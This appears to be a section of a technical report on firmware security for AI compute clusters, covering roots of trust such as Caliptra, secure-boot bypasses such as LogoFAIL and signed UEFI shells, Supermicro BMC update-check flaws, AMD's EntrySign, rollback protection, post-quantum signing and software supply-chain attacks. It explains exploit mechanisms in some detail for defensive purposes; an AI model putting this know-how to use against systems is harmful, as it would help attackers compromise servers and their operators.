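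CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes two modes. In passive mode, Caliptra mainly keeps records. The surrounding chip hashes each piece of firmware and stores the hash in Caliptra before running that firmware. Caliptra can hold eight hashes before its own firmware has loaded. If there are more, the record would be incomplete, so the chip must turn off signed reports until the next full restart.

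Version 2 of Caliptra introduced a subsystem mode, in which Caliptra also authorizes the chip's other firmware before that firmware runs. Another component, typically a BMC, delivers the files. A compromised BMC could stop the accelerator from starting by withholding the files, but it could not substitute its own without a valid signature.

Caliptra's firmware carries two signatures, one from the chip's supplier and one from the chip's owner. The owner's signature could protect an AI company against a stolen supplier key, but only if the chip holds a hash of the owner's key in its fuses. Otherwise Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware file, and an attacker with the supplier's key could put a different key in its place. Caliptra would include that key in its signed report, so an operator who checked the report could still notice the change.

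Caliptra is not designed to stop attackers who open the chip's package, and it depends on the surrounding chip for some measurements. The specification lists false measurements from that chip as a threat but gives no countermeasure in that entry. The security consultancy NCC Group (2023) spent 30 person-days examining an early version and confirmed that the developers had fixed every problem it reported. That review came two years before version 2.1. Bryankel reports wide adoption but does not list the accelerators that contain Caliptra, so a buyer has to ask about each model.

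Secure boot on the host doesn't check the firmware inside accelerators, network cards or the BMC. Each has its own processor and memory and needs its own chain of trust. *Hardware Secure Boot*, by Kelly, Edery and colleagues, starts from the variety of such devices in cloud servers. In 2019, Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues found no standard way for graphics or network cards to report their firmware to a customer. Caliptra is meant to provide one, and its scope now includes processors, accelerators, network cards, drives, BMCs and power supplies.

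Google's *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* describes trials in which the company used its own type of separate chip to protect the boot flash of a host, a BMC and a network card.

A BMC can also check its own firmware. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* proposes a design for OpenBMC that starts from a root of trust built into the BMC's processor. A first boot loader starts a second, which checks and measures the BMC's Linux kernel before running it. The design lets developers switch off verification with a jumper on the board, so an operator who adopts it should inspect the jumper as well as the software settings.

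More roots of trust also mean more firmware to maintain, because the chips that hold them need updates too.

### Code and data that the checks leave out

Boot Guard checks only the initial boot block. If the server maker's code does not check everything that follows, an attacker can alter a later part of the firmware and Boot Guard's check will still pass. Gaps can remain even when signatures cover all the code, because firmware also reads data that anyone with administrator rights on the host may be able to change.

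LogoFAIL is the best-known example. Many computers show a company logo at start-up, and makers often let customers replace it. Binarly's *Finding LogoFAIL* (2023) reported flaws in the code that reads these logos. The flaws affected all major device makers and both x86 and ARM processors. Some firmware loads the logo from a drive partition, or from a part of the flash chip that no signature covers.

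The firmware uses numbers in a picture file, such as its width and height, to calculate how much memory to reserve. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) summarizes an attack in which these numbers are so large that the calculation overflows and gives too small a result. The firmware then writes past the end of the reserved memory and ends up running the attacker's data as code. This happens before the operating system starts, and Binarly found that the firmware had none of the usual defenses against such errors.

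LogoFAIL bypasses both Secure Boot and Boot Guard because it leaves the firmware's code unchanged and its signature valid. Measured boot would also miss the attack if it recorded the code but not the logo image. Researchers had demonstrated the same kind of attack in 2009, and automated tests with random input crashed the newer image parsers within seconds. Firmware developers should therefore treat every file that firmware reads as possibly hostile. Data center servers have little use for a custom logo, so their makers could remove the feature.

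Firmware has improved since then, but not enough to rely on. Matrosov and Pagani studied 80,000 UEFI firmware images and found that the average number of flaws per image is falling, but 98% of the images released in 2025 still had at least one high-severity flaw. This percentage does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could use against a particular server.

### Dangerous programs with valid signatures

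Secure Boot also fails when it accepts a program that an attacker can misuse. Pagani and Vasilenko (2025), in *Signed and Dangerous*, examined about 4,000 recent firmware images for PCs and servers. A typical image accepted about 1,500 of the signed programs in their database, and some accepted more than 4,000. An attacker needs only one flawed program among them and can copy it to a machine that has never used it.

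These programs included 30 copies of the UEFI shell, a debugging tool that can, by design, write to any address in memory. An attacker can therefore use it to overwrite the values that Secure Boot relies on without exploiting a bug in the shell. The firmware then runs unsigned code.

A related flaw affected AI servers in 2026. Some makers keep a UEFI shell in the firmware chip and hide it from the start-up menu when Secure Boot is on. CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* (2026) explains that an attacker who can add menu entries may still be able to start the shell. Gigabyte traced the flaw in its products to AMI code that failed to remove every entry for the shell when there were several.

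On some Cisco servers, the shell was available as an ordinary start-up option. Cisco's list of affected models includes the C880A M8, which holds eight NVIDIA B300 accelerators, and the C885A M8, which Cisco markets for training large language models. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs a valid account on the server or physical access to it. Cisco's fix removes the shell's memory-writing commands when Secure Boot is on. When Cisco published its advisory on September 8, the fix was ready for the C880A but not for the C885A. Cisco knew of public demonstration code but no malicious use.

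CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists 22 companies for this flaw. Four are affected and two are not. The status of the other 16, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, is unknown.

Old shims cause a similar problem. In 2026, ESET reported 11 shims that Microsoft had signed years earlier and that most UEFI machines still accepted. These shims accept old versions of GRUB 2, some of which can load unsigned code. One shim flaw also let an attacker hide a revoked certificate. Each signed file stored the length of its signature in two places. The code that checked for revoked certificates read one, and the code that verified the signature read the other. An attacker could change the length used by the revocation check so that it examined the wrong data, while the signature check still succeeded.

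Microsoft's certificate for these shims expired on June 27, 2026, but Secure Boot ignores the expiry date, so Microsoft had to add the 11 hashes to the rejection list, which has little room. Machines typically reserve 32 kilobytes for the list, enough for at most about 1,000 SHA-256 hashes, while Pagani and Vasilenko's database contains about 8,900 signed programs. In 2020, the hashes for a single set of flaws took up about a third of the space.

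Newer shims save space by rejecting every version below a minimum number. But the shim itself enforces this rule, so an attacker can get around it by installing a shim from before the rule existed. The old shim must therefore go on the firmware's own rejection list.

The main cases from 2025 and 2026 affect different groups of servers:

| Case | Servers at risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3052, a signed firmware-update tool that can write to memory the attacker chooses | Those that accept Microsoft's certificate for other companies' software | 14 hashes added to the rejection list |
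| 30 signed UEFI shells, September 2025 | Hundreds of device models from seven makers, which Pagani and Vasilenko did not name | Disable the shell when Secure Boot is on |
| 11 old shims, June 2026 | Those that accept the same Microsoft certificate | Rejection-list update of June 9 |
| UEFI shell in the firmware chip, September 2026 | Cisco UCS, Gigabyte and others with affected AMI or Insyde firmware | New firmware |

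Another notice, CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), covers programs signed with device makers' own keys, so removing Microsoft's certificate would not block them.

The operator of a uniform AI cluster can considerably shorten the list of accepted programs by replacing general certificates with its own key. It should test this on a few machines first, since network cards and accelerators may carry start-up drivers that need Microsoft's certificate. Measured boot can also reveal an old shim that has a valid signature, because its hash differs from that of the shim the operator installed.

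Attackers have already built malware that exploits flawed signed programs. Matrosov and Pagani describe HybridPetya, which imitates the NotPetya malware and uses one such program, from 2024, to get past Secure Boot on outdated machines. ESET found it on a site where people share suspicious files, but that does not show that it infected anyone.

### Changes after start-up

Secure boot and measured boot examine code as it loads. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running operating system or firmware, the start-up record stays the same and still matches the reference values.

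Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues reduce this gap by continuing to measure software after start-up. The operating system records the hash of each new program or changed file, and a separate server compares the hashes with a list of allowed software. This can reveal a malicious program when it loads, but not code that an attacker writes directly into the memory of a running program. An attacker who controls the kernel may also be able to prevent new measurements, because the operating system takes them.

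A restart repeats the start-up checks and removes code that exists only in memory, but a server may go for weeks without one during a long training run. The BMC can go even longer without a check, because restarting the host does not restart the BMC. Operators therefore need to schedule BMC restarts separately and make sure each one triggers the BMC's own check from its root of trust.

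## How a firmware update is authenticated

Start-up checks examine firmware that is already on a chip. Most firmware gets there through an update, in which an administrator or a program sends the device a file, called an image, that the device either installs or rejects. An attacker who gets a device to install a malicious image can run code that survives restarts and operating system reinstalls.

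A sound update check takes seven steps, in this order:

1. The device copies the image into memory that nobody else can change, and treats every length and count in it as possibly hostile.
2. It settles which bytes the signature must cover, using its own rules and not the image's.
3. It hashes those bytes.
4. It verifies the signature on the hash with a public key that the image cannot change.
5. It compares the image's version number, which the signature also covers, with a minimum stored in the device.
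6. It writes exactly the bytes it has checked.
7. At the next start, the root of trust checks the firmware again.

Steps 1 and 2 are the most exposed because the device has not yet verified who made the image. Step 6 matters because if a device checks a file and then reads it again to install it, an attacker can swap the file between the two reads. Step 7 catches changes that bypassed the update program, such as those an attacker makes with a programming tool clipped to the flash chip.

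### Errors before the signature check

In January 2025, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* announced three flaws in how its BMCs check updates and credited Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA with finding them. Two of the flaws, CVE-2024-10238 and CVE-2024-10239, are failures of step 1. A Supermicro image contains tables that give their own sizes and counts. According to Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025), one function copied as many bytes as the image specified into a 1,024-byte buffer, and another repeated a copying loop as many times as the image specified. In both cases, too large a number overflows the memory and lets an attacker run code on the BMC.

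The attacker's image doesn't need a valid signature, because the damage happens before the BMC checks it. Supermicro repaired both functions by comparing the number with the space available. Developers can avoid most such errors by reading as little of the image as possible before the signature check. If the signature and a short header always have the same size and position, an attacker has few numbers to falsify.

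### Why a checksum does not authenticate

A checksum is a number that reveals accidental damage to a file, such as a bit that flipped during a download. Suppose a file contains the numbers 12, 34 and 56, and a device accepts the file if its numbers and the checksum add up to a multiple of 100. The maker sets the checksum to 98, which gives 200. An attacker who changes 34 to 90 only has to change the checksum to 42 to make the total 200 again, and the device will accept the altered file.

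To authenticate a firmware file, the device needs proof that the file's maker used a secret that the attacker doesn't have. Replacing the checksum with a SHA-256 hash would not provide this proof, because an attacker who can alter the file can also replace an unsigned hash inside it.

Some older AMD processors accepted updates to their microcode, the firmware that controls how a processor carries out complex instructions, without proof that the updates came from AMD. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) found that the update mechanism, which AMD introduced in 1999 and kept for several generations, verified a checksum. An attacker could therefore install any microcode on two of those generations, the K8 and K10, according to *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020). The 2020 paper also presents a microcode update that makes the processor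 require an HMAC on later updates. This was an improvement, but an HMAC requires the device to hold the same secret key as the maker, so anyone who extracts the key can approve their own updates. A digital signature avoids this weakness because the device holds only the public key, which can verify updates but not approve them.

### Supermicro's images chose what the BMC checked

Supermicro's X12 boards had several improvements over the older board in the PMFault experiments, including signed BMC firmware. CVE-2024-10237, the remaining flaw in the January 2025 bulletin, let an attacker bypass the signature check without breaking the signature.

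In the check that Supermicro intended, as Binarly describes it, the BMC takes the public key from its own flash chip and the signature from the new image. It then reads a list, inside the image, of the regions that make up the firmware. It joins the signed regions end to end, computes their SHA-512 hash and verifies the signature with RSA-4096. Both algorithms are strong, but the check was flawed because the BMC relied on the list before verifying that it was genuine.

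For example, in a toy image with four blocks, the BMC always starts the program in block 2, and the maker has signed the hash of its list followed by its program.

| Block | Genuine image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maker's list: "hash blocks 1 and 2" | Attacker's list: "hash blocks 3 and 4" |
| 2 | Maker's program | Attacker's program |
| 3 | Empty | Copy of the maker's list |
| 4 | Empty | Copy of the maker's program |

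In both images, the BMC hashes the maker's list and then the maker's program. The hashes are identical, so the maker's signature is valid for both. But when the BMC restarts, it runs block 2, which in the altered image contains code the BMC never hashed.

The real images had enough unused space for this kind of move. Binarly confirmed in an emulator that an altered image passed the check and ran Binarly's program at start-up. An attacker needs administrator rights on the host or on the BMC's web page. Binarly found hundreds of affected products in its collection of Supermicro firmware, while Supermicro's bulletin lists about 100 models.

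### Three rounds of repairs

The January 2025 repair was not enough, and Supermicro needed two more. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) traces the repairs on two motherboards, the X12STW-F and the X13SEM-F, which use different versions of the check.

| Flaw | Made public | Board | Checks already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-10237 | January 2025 | X12STW-F | None on the contents of the list |
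| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | X12STW-F | Approved positions for regions; approved regions for the "signed" mark |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | X13SEM-F | None on the contents of the list |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | X12STW-F | Fixed position for the list; an entry that includes that position |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | X13SEM-F | The same two checks |

Supermicro's first fix checked each entry in the list but not where the list came from. The BMC still searched the image for a list and used the first one it found. Binarly exploited this vulnerability, now CVE-2025-7937, by placing its own list ahead of the genuine one. The new list's single entry had an approved name and position and was large enough to hold all the genuine regions one after another, so the hash was still correct. A malicious boot loader could then be put in the space the genuine one normally occupies.

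The X13SEM-F always kept its list in the same place, so an attacker couldn't put another list in front of it, but the attacker could still change the list itself. Binarly altered 512 bytes of the BMC's Linux kernel, copied the original bytes to an unused area and changed the list so that the BMC hashed the copy. The altered kernel ran because the root-of-trust feature that Supermicro advertises for this board checked only the boot loader at start-up. CVE-2025-6198 therefore combined a failure of step 2 with a gap in step 7. Binarly also reported that the board used test keys for parts of its start-up check. Supermicro replied that other code checked the firmware with production keys, but an attacker could bypass that check too.

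The September 2025 repair was meant to tie the list to the hash by requiring the list to be in a fixed position and to contain an entry that included this position. But the X12STW-F accepted an entry that was one byte long and not marked as signed, so the attacker's list remained outside the hash. Supermicro had also removed the January checks, so the attacker could again add entries. On the X13SEM-F, Binarly split the entry for the list in two. One part covered a single byte in the required position, and the other pointed to a copy of the rest. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that the researchers also corrected the list's checksum by changing two bytes.

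Each of these repairs blocked features of the previous demonstration, but none enforced the rule that the demonstrations had broken: the hash must cover the list the BMC actually uses and all the code it will later run.

The January 2026 repair comes much closer to that rule. On the X12STW-F, from version 01.08.08, the BMC must read the same list that it hashes, and the list must have the right position, its full size and a mark showing that it is signed. Any change to the list now changes the hash. On the X13SEM-F, Ivanov examined version 01.06.10, which lets list entries begin only at the very start of the image or at a position near the end that holds the signature, so they can no longer skip any important region. Ivanov concludes that the flaws in the check are fixed.

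He still criticizes Supermicro for signing with the same key, which leaves the old, flawed images with valid signatures. He also objects that the repaired BMCs reject those images only because the images' regions are in positions that the new rules forbid. If someone finds a flaw in version 01.08.08, and later versions keep the same layout, this rule won't stop an attacker from reinstalling that version.

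The other criticism is that Supermicro put the X13SEM-F's new checks in the BMC's main operating system, whereas the older check ran in OP-TEE, a protected environment separate from that system. An attacker with full control of the BMC may be able to skip the new checks. The repair should therefore stop a false image uploaded through the normal route, but it may not stop an intruder who already controls the BMC from making that control permanent.

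Binarly found a simpler design in another Supermicro board, the X12STL-F, whose own code specifies the signed regions, so an image cannot move them. Including each region's position in the hash would also have exposed the move. On the X12STL-F, however, Supermicro had not turned on the root of trust in the BMC chip, so when the researchers rewrote the flash chip with a programming tool, the BMC ran their firmware.

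No confirmed attack has used these flaws. Supermicro knew of none in January 2025. *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, MITRE's public record for CVE-2025-12006, includes a CISA entry that lists no exploitation but rates the possible technical impact as total. Operators can detect every image described here by comparing a hash of the complete file with the one on Supermicro's website, because that hash also covers the unused areas. This check protects an administrator who is tricked into installing a false file, but not a BMC that an attacker updates directly.

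### EntrySign: a signature check with the wrong hash

AMD's newer processors accept microcode only with an RSA signature, but five Google researchers found a way, which they named EntrySign, to forge that signature. The fault was in the cryptography itself, whereas Supermicro's cryptography worked and the fault was in the code around it.

Like Boot Guard, AMD's design stores only a short value computed from the public key. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains that each microcode patch carries the full 2,048-bit key, and that the processor reduces this key to 128 bits and compares the result with the value AMD burned into the chip. This is safe as long as nobody can produce another key with the same 128-bit value.

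AMD computed that value with AES-CMAC, which is not a hash function. Like HMAC, it is a way for two parties with a shared secret key to check each other's messages. It works through a message block by block:

new value = E(old value ⊕ block)

E stands for encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit in a way that is easy to undo. Anyone with the secret key can also decrypt, so they can work backward from any desired result to the block that produces it. The toy register in the previous section had the same weakness. A proper hash function has no key, and there is no practical way to work backward from its output.

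AMD's microcode signature scheme depended on a key that every affected processor had to contain. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the researchers' warning that extracting the key from one chip would compromise all the others. The key was also already public, because AMD had used an example key printed in a NIST standard. AMD kept using it from the first Zen generation until at least the fourth.

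With this key, the researchers could generate many false public keys that all had the right 128-bit value, but they still needed a matching signing key. Genuine RSA keys are too hard to factor, but a forged one is usually not the product of just two large primes, and some have factors that are easy to find. The researchers searched until they found one they could factor, then calculated the signing key from its factors. They could also alter a genuine patch while keeping its signature valid, because AMD had used AES-CMAC on the patch's contents too.

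AMD rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10 because an attacker first needs administrator rights on the host. The flaw affects AMD's EPYC server processors from the 7001 to the 9005 series. It matters most for SEV, a feature that encrypts the memory of a rented virtual machine so that the server's owner cannot read it. The owner could defeat that protection by loading false microcode. EntrySign affects AI servers with AMD hosts, but not the racks described earlier, which use processors designed by NVIDIA. MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of real attacks.

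AMD replaced AES-CMAC with a secure hash function. A separate security processor installs the new check before the main cores can load any microcode, so an attacker cannot load malicious microcode first. The fix has been slow to reach servers. Google reported the flaw in September 2024, and AMD gave customers a fix in December, but each server maker then had to include it in its own start-up firmware. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that a server without that firmware cannot verify newer microcode, and that the last compatible release dates from October 2025. An operator who postponed the firmware update can therefore miss every later microcode fix. If an outdated Linux kernel on such a server tries to load a newer patch, the server may fall back to the old microcode in its start-up firmware.

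### Rollback counters and faulty updates

A correct signature check still accepts old versions. On the X13SEM-F, Binarly replaced firmware version 01.04.15 with the older 01.02.33. The September 2025 version fixed CVE-2025-6198 but still accepted version 01.03.47, which contained that flaw. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore reinstall the vulnerable version and exploit it.

A rollback counter prevents an attacker from installing older firmware that still has a valid signature. The supplier gives each image a security number, and the device stores the lowest number it will accept. The signature must cover the number, or an attacker could edit it. The device must also keep the minimum where malicious firmware cannot lower it. One method is to store it in a row of fuses, which the device can burn but never restore. If each increase uses up one fuse, a chip with 32 fuses can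 raise its minimum 32 times.

The security number should therefore increase only when a release fixes a serious flaw, which also leaves operators some freedom to return to earlier versions. Suppose versions 1.0 and 1.1 have security number 1, and versions 1.2 and 1.3 have security number 2. A device with a minimum security number of 2 can go back from 1.3 to 1.2 but not to 1.1.

The drawback is that the operator cannot return to version 1.1 if 1.2 is faulty. If 1.2 makes accelerators crash under heavy load, for example, the operator has to wait for the supplier to repair it. In a uniform cluster, thousands of compute trays could be waiting for the same repair. The supplier can shorten the wait by releasing 1.1 again with only the security fix and the higher number, but someone still has to build, test and sign that release.

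Operators can avoid most of this risk if the device separates installing a version from raising the minimum security number. They can run the new version on real work for a few days and raise the minimum only when it has proved stable. Until then an attacker can still install the old version, so the delay should be short if the update fixes a flaw that attackers already use. Operators also need to update the device's recovery copy before raising the minimum. If that copy's security number is below the new minimum, the device will reject it after a failure.

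In January 2026, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data center hardware, published S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for devices. S.O.L.I.D. makes rollback protection mandatory for firmware, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. A reviewer can still report that a device is secure when it misses a requirement, so buyers should read the reviewer's report and not just ask whether one exists.

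### Signatures that quantum computers cannot forge

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA signatures by factoring the numbers in their keys, and could break elliptic-curve signatures, the other common type, in a similar way. An attacker with such a computer could calculate a supplier's private signing key from the public key stored in any of its devices. Post-quantum signatures rely on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently.

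Firmware needs quantum-resistant signatures earlier than most software. An ordinary update can add a new algorithm to a web server, but a root of trust often has its verification code in read-only memory. If that code can verify only RSA signatures, the device will depend on RSA for as long as it is in use. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes the NSA's warning that firmware may need a quantum-resistant root of trust years before the rest of the system. gHale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the agency urged buyers to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which may be impossible to update after purchase.

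The NSA's rules for US national security systems, known as CNSA 2.0, allow three post-quantum schemes for firmware:

| Scheme | What a forger would have to do | Burden on the signer | Approved use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS | Run a hash function backward | Never use a one-time key twice | Firmware and software only |
| XMSS | Run a hash function backward | Never use a one-time key twice | Firmware and software only |
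| ML-DSA-87 | Solve a hard problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions | No record of past signatures | Any signature |

LMS and XMSS build on a simple scheme in which the signer picks two secret random numbers for every bit of the hash to be signed and publishes the hash of each number. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published ones. A forger would need some of the unrevealed numbers, and could get them only by running the hash function backward.

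Such a key can safely make only one signature. A second signature reveals more of the secret numbers, and an attacker who has enough of them can sign a different file. LMS and XMSS use a more compact version of this scheme and join many one-time keys into a tree of hashes, so a device has to store only the hash at the top. A tree with 20 levels can produce about a million (2²⁰) signatures, which is more than enough for a firmware supplier.

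The supplier must keep an exact record of the keys it has used. A routine mistake, such as restoring a signing machine from yesterday's backup, can erase the latest entries and make the machine use today's keys again. Encryption Consulting, which sells signing services, notes that any reuse breaks security and that the rules require strict tracking in dedicated signing hardware, without exception.

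ML-DSA avoids this burden, so it is easier to use for a company that signs in several places. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 384 for a signature made with a 3,072-bit RSA key, but the difference hardly matters in a 64-megabyte BMC image. NSA guidance permits either approach and, among the hash-based options, recommends LMS with 192-bit hashes.

Recent research gives suppliers a reason to prefer hash-based schemes such as LMS and XMSS, which do not depend on lattices, for roots of trust. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published quantum algorithms that weaken the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes Anthropic as "somewhat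 less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Small doubts matter more for code that nobody can change for ten years than for a website.

A supplier that does not want to rely on one signature scheme can have the device require both an RSA signature and a post-quantum one. A device that accepts either is no safer than one that accepts only RSA, because an attacker would only need to forge the RSA signature.

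### Official deadlines

Starting January 1, 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. By 2030, firmware and software signing for these systems must use only the algorithms in CNSA 2.0. According to NSA slides (Stern, 2026), all equipment in these systems should support quantum-resistant algorithms by 2030, and the systems should have completed the transition to them by 2031.

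For other federal agencies, an executive order moved the deadline up from 2035. Otto gives the new date as 2030, while *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives 2031, possibly because different parts of the change have different deadlines. NIST's final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026), treats code signing as a separate use case. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030. NIST still permits deprecated algorithms, but their users accept a known risk.

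These dates bind a private AI company only if it runs government systems or a contract imposes them. They still matter for its purchases, because servers it buys in 2027 may well be running in 2031. S.O.L.I.D. already requires post-quantum signatures on production firmware.

Products may not support post-quantum signatures yet. Ivezic (2026) reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* that MITRE, a US research organization, found that suppliers already ship post-quantum key exchange but that signatures lag behind. A buyer therefore needs to ask which signature schemes the read-only code in each BMC, accelerator and network card can verify, and whether the operator can turn off RSA.

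## How updates are built, signed and delivered to a cluster

A device's signature check accepts whatever the supplier has signed, so an update's safety depends on the steps before that check. Developers write source code, a build server turns it into an image, and the supplier signs the image and stores it for download. The operator then downloads it, tests it on a few machines and installs it on the rest. Each of these steps has failed at least once in recent years.

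| Step | A real failure | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Source | XZ Utils, 2024: a trusted maintainer added a backdoor | A second reviewer for every change |
| Build | SolarWinds, 2020: an implant swapped a file during compilation | Independent rebuilds |
| Signing | PKfail, 2024: computer makers shipped a test key whose secret half had leaked | Keys in dedicated hardware, and a ban on test keys |
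| Storage | Mistral AI, 2026: attackers put a false release in a public package registry | Proof of where each file was built |
| Download | OpenAI, 2026: a signing job fetched a malicious package | Exact versions and a waiting period |
| Trial | CrowdStrike, 2024: a faulty file went to millions of computers at once | A small first group |
| Wider release | OpenAI, 2026: new protections had not yet reached two employees' devices | A deadline for the last machines |

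Most of these cases involve ordinary software, but they also matter for firmware, because firmware suppliers use similar build systems and the servers that send firmware to a cluster run ordinary software.

### A backdoor from a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project and became one of its maintainers, while other accounts pressed the tired original maintainer to share control. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key control some servers through SSH, their remote login service.

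The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public source repository, so anyone who reviewed the repository would have missed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor five weeks later after noticing that SSH logins took about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had mainly reached test versions of Linux, because distributors try new software there before moving it to the stable versions that most servers run.

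The release had a valid signature from someone authorized to sign it. A supplier can guard against this by requiring a second person to approve every change and by building only from the reviewed repository. SLSA, a framework that grades how well a software producer protects its build process, now covers source code too. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), a project can record who made each change and whether it met the review rules, and customers can reject software that lacks this record.

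BMC firmware can be too large to review in full. Matrosov and Pagani decompiled one BMC's firmware and counted 8.9 million lines of code, compared with 6.5 million for a standard Linux kernel. With that much code, reviewers can realistically check only the changes in each new version and have to trust the code that was already there.

### An implant on the build server

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and US government agencies used to manage their networks. Intruders broke into the company's build system and tested their method by putting harmless code in an Orion update from October 2019. By February 2020 they were inserting a real backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the infected program and sent it out through its normal updates (Krebs on Security, 2021).

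CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how the implant on the build server worked. Every second, the implant looked for the program that compiles Orion. When compilation began, it replaced one source file with a malicious version, then restored the original afterward, so a developer who inspected the source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. It checked the hashes of both files before the swap, because a failed build would have led developers to investigate.

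As many as 18,000 customers received the update, but the attackers seem to have pursued only a few hundred of them (SecurityWeek). An attacker with access to a firmware supplier's build server could similarly pick out a few AI companies among thousands of customers.

Reproducible builds can reveal an implant that alters a program while it is being built. A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. Two organizations can therefore build the program on separate machines and compare hashes. If an implant has altered one of the builds, the hashes will differ.

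Ordinary builds often fail this test even when nobody has tampered with them. Many tools write the current time into the file, so a build at 10:01 has a different hash from one at 10:00. Developers have to keep the date, the order of files and the version of every tool the same across builds. They must also compare images before signing, or leave the signature out of the comparison.

Reproducible builds would not have caught the XZ backdoor if both builders had started from the same packaged release, because both would have produced the same infected program. The method is also hard to apply to closed firmware because outsiders don't have the source code. An operator can rebuild OpenBMC from public source, but it would have to ask the supplier of closed accelerator firmware to pay for an independent rebuild.

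### Valid provenance on malicious packages

Build provenance is a signed record of which system built a file, from which source and with which settings. It is easier to produce than a reproducible build, because nobody has to build the program twice. A customer can use it to reject a file built by an unknown system, but the record is only as reliable as the build system that makes it.

TanStack is a family of open-source tools for web developers, distributed through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes without stealing a password for the registry, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

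TanStack's build service ran code from a stranger's proposed change with the project's own privileges. That code left a malicious file in a cache, a store of reusable files, and a later release build loaded that file. The malware took a temporary publishing credential from the build machine's memory. The malicious packages carried valid provenance that correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so a customer who checked these details would have accepted them.

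SLSA puts the build system at Level 2, disputing reports that the packages met its Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and authenticated records. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot affect one another or reach the signing credentials, which would have blocked this route. SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but the distinction is sound, and buyers can ask firmware suppliers whether their build systems meet these extra requirements. Even Level 3 shows only that the system built the program faithfully from its source code, which could itself be malicious.

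Outside researchers noticed the TanStack attack within about 20 minutes, and the project admits that it could have lasted much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken some tests. Both infected release runs failed, but the packages were already public by then. A release system should publish only after all tests pass, and should raise an alarm if a file from a failed run is published.

### Who can use a signing key

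A supplier should keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. This protects the key from being copied, but an intruder who gets into the signing system may still be able to sign files with it. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes attacks on two Linux distributors in August 2008. Fedora kept its key on a server, protected by a passphrase that staff typed into the same machine, so an intruder could have recorded the passphrase and copied the key. Red Hat kept its key in special hardware and believes the key never left it, but the attacker used Red Hat's system to sign several malicious versions of a login program.

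Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to stealing the key. Protecting the key in hardware makes recovery easier, because the attacker can no longer sign files once the intrusion ends. A supplier also needs to control who can request a signature, require a second person's approval and keep a record of every file signed.

PKfail was a simpler failure, in which several computer makers shipped hundreds of models with a test key in their firmware. AMI had supplied the makers with sample firmware that included a test platform key, which controls Secure Boot's lists of accepted and rejected programs. The test key's certificate was labeled "DO NOT TRUST", and each maker was supposed to replace it. The secret half of one such key was later available on the public code-sharing site GitHub for six months. Anyone with that secret half and administrator rights on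 an affected machine could make Secure Boot accept malicious code. An automatic check of the firmware's keys against a list of test keys before each release could have stopped the shipment.

A leaked key is especially hard to replace if the hardware permanently stores its hash. In 2023, criminals published keys stolen from the motherboard maker MSI, including some that Boot Guard uses. Write-once fuses store the hash of such a key, so MSI could not replace the key on machines it had already sold.

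Two attacks in 2026 put OpenAI's code-signing keys at risk. In March, a malicious package ran inside the automated job that signs its Mac applications. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably did not obtain the signing certificate, but replaced it anyway (OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026)). In May, the TanStack malware infected two employees' devices and reached code repositories that contained signing keys for OpenAI's Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android applications. The attackers took some credentials, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone misused them (OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026)). The keys should not have been in code repositories, where every developer with access could copy them.

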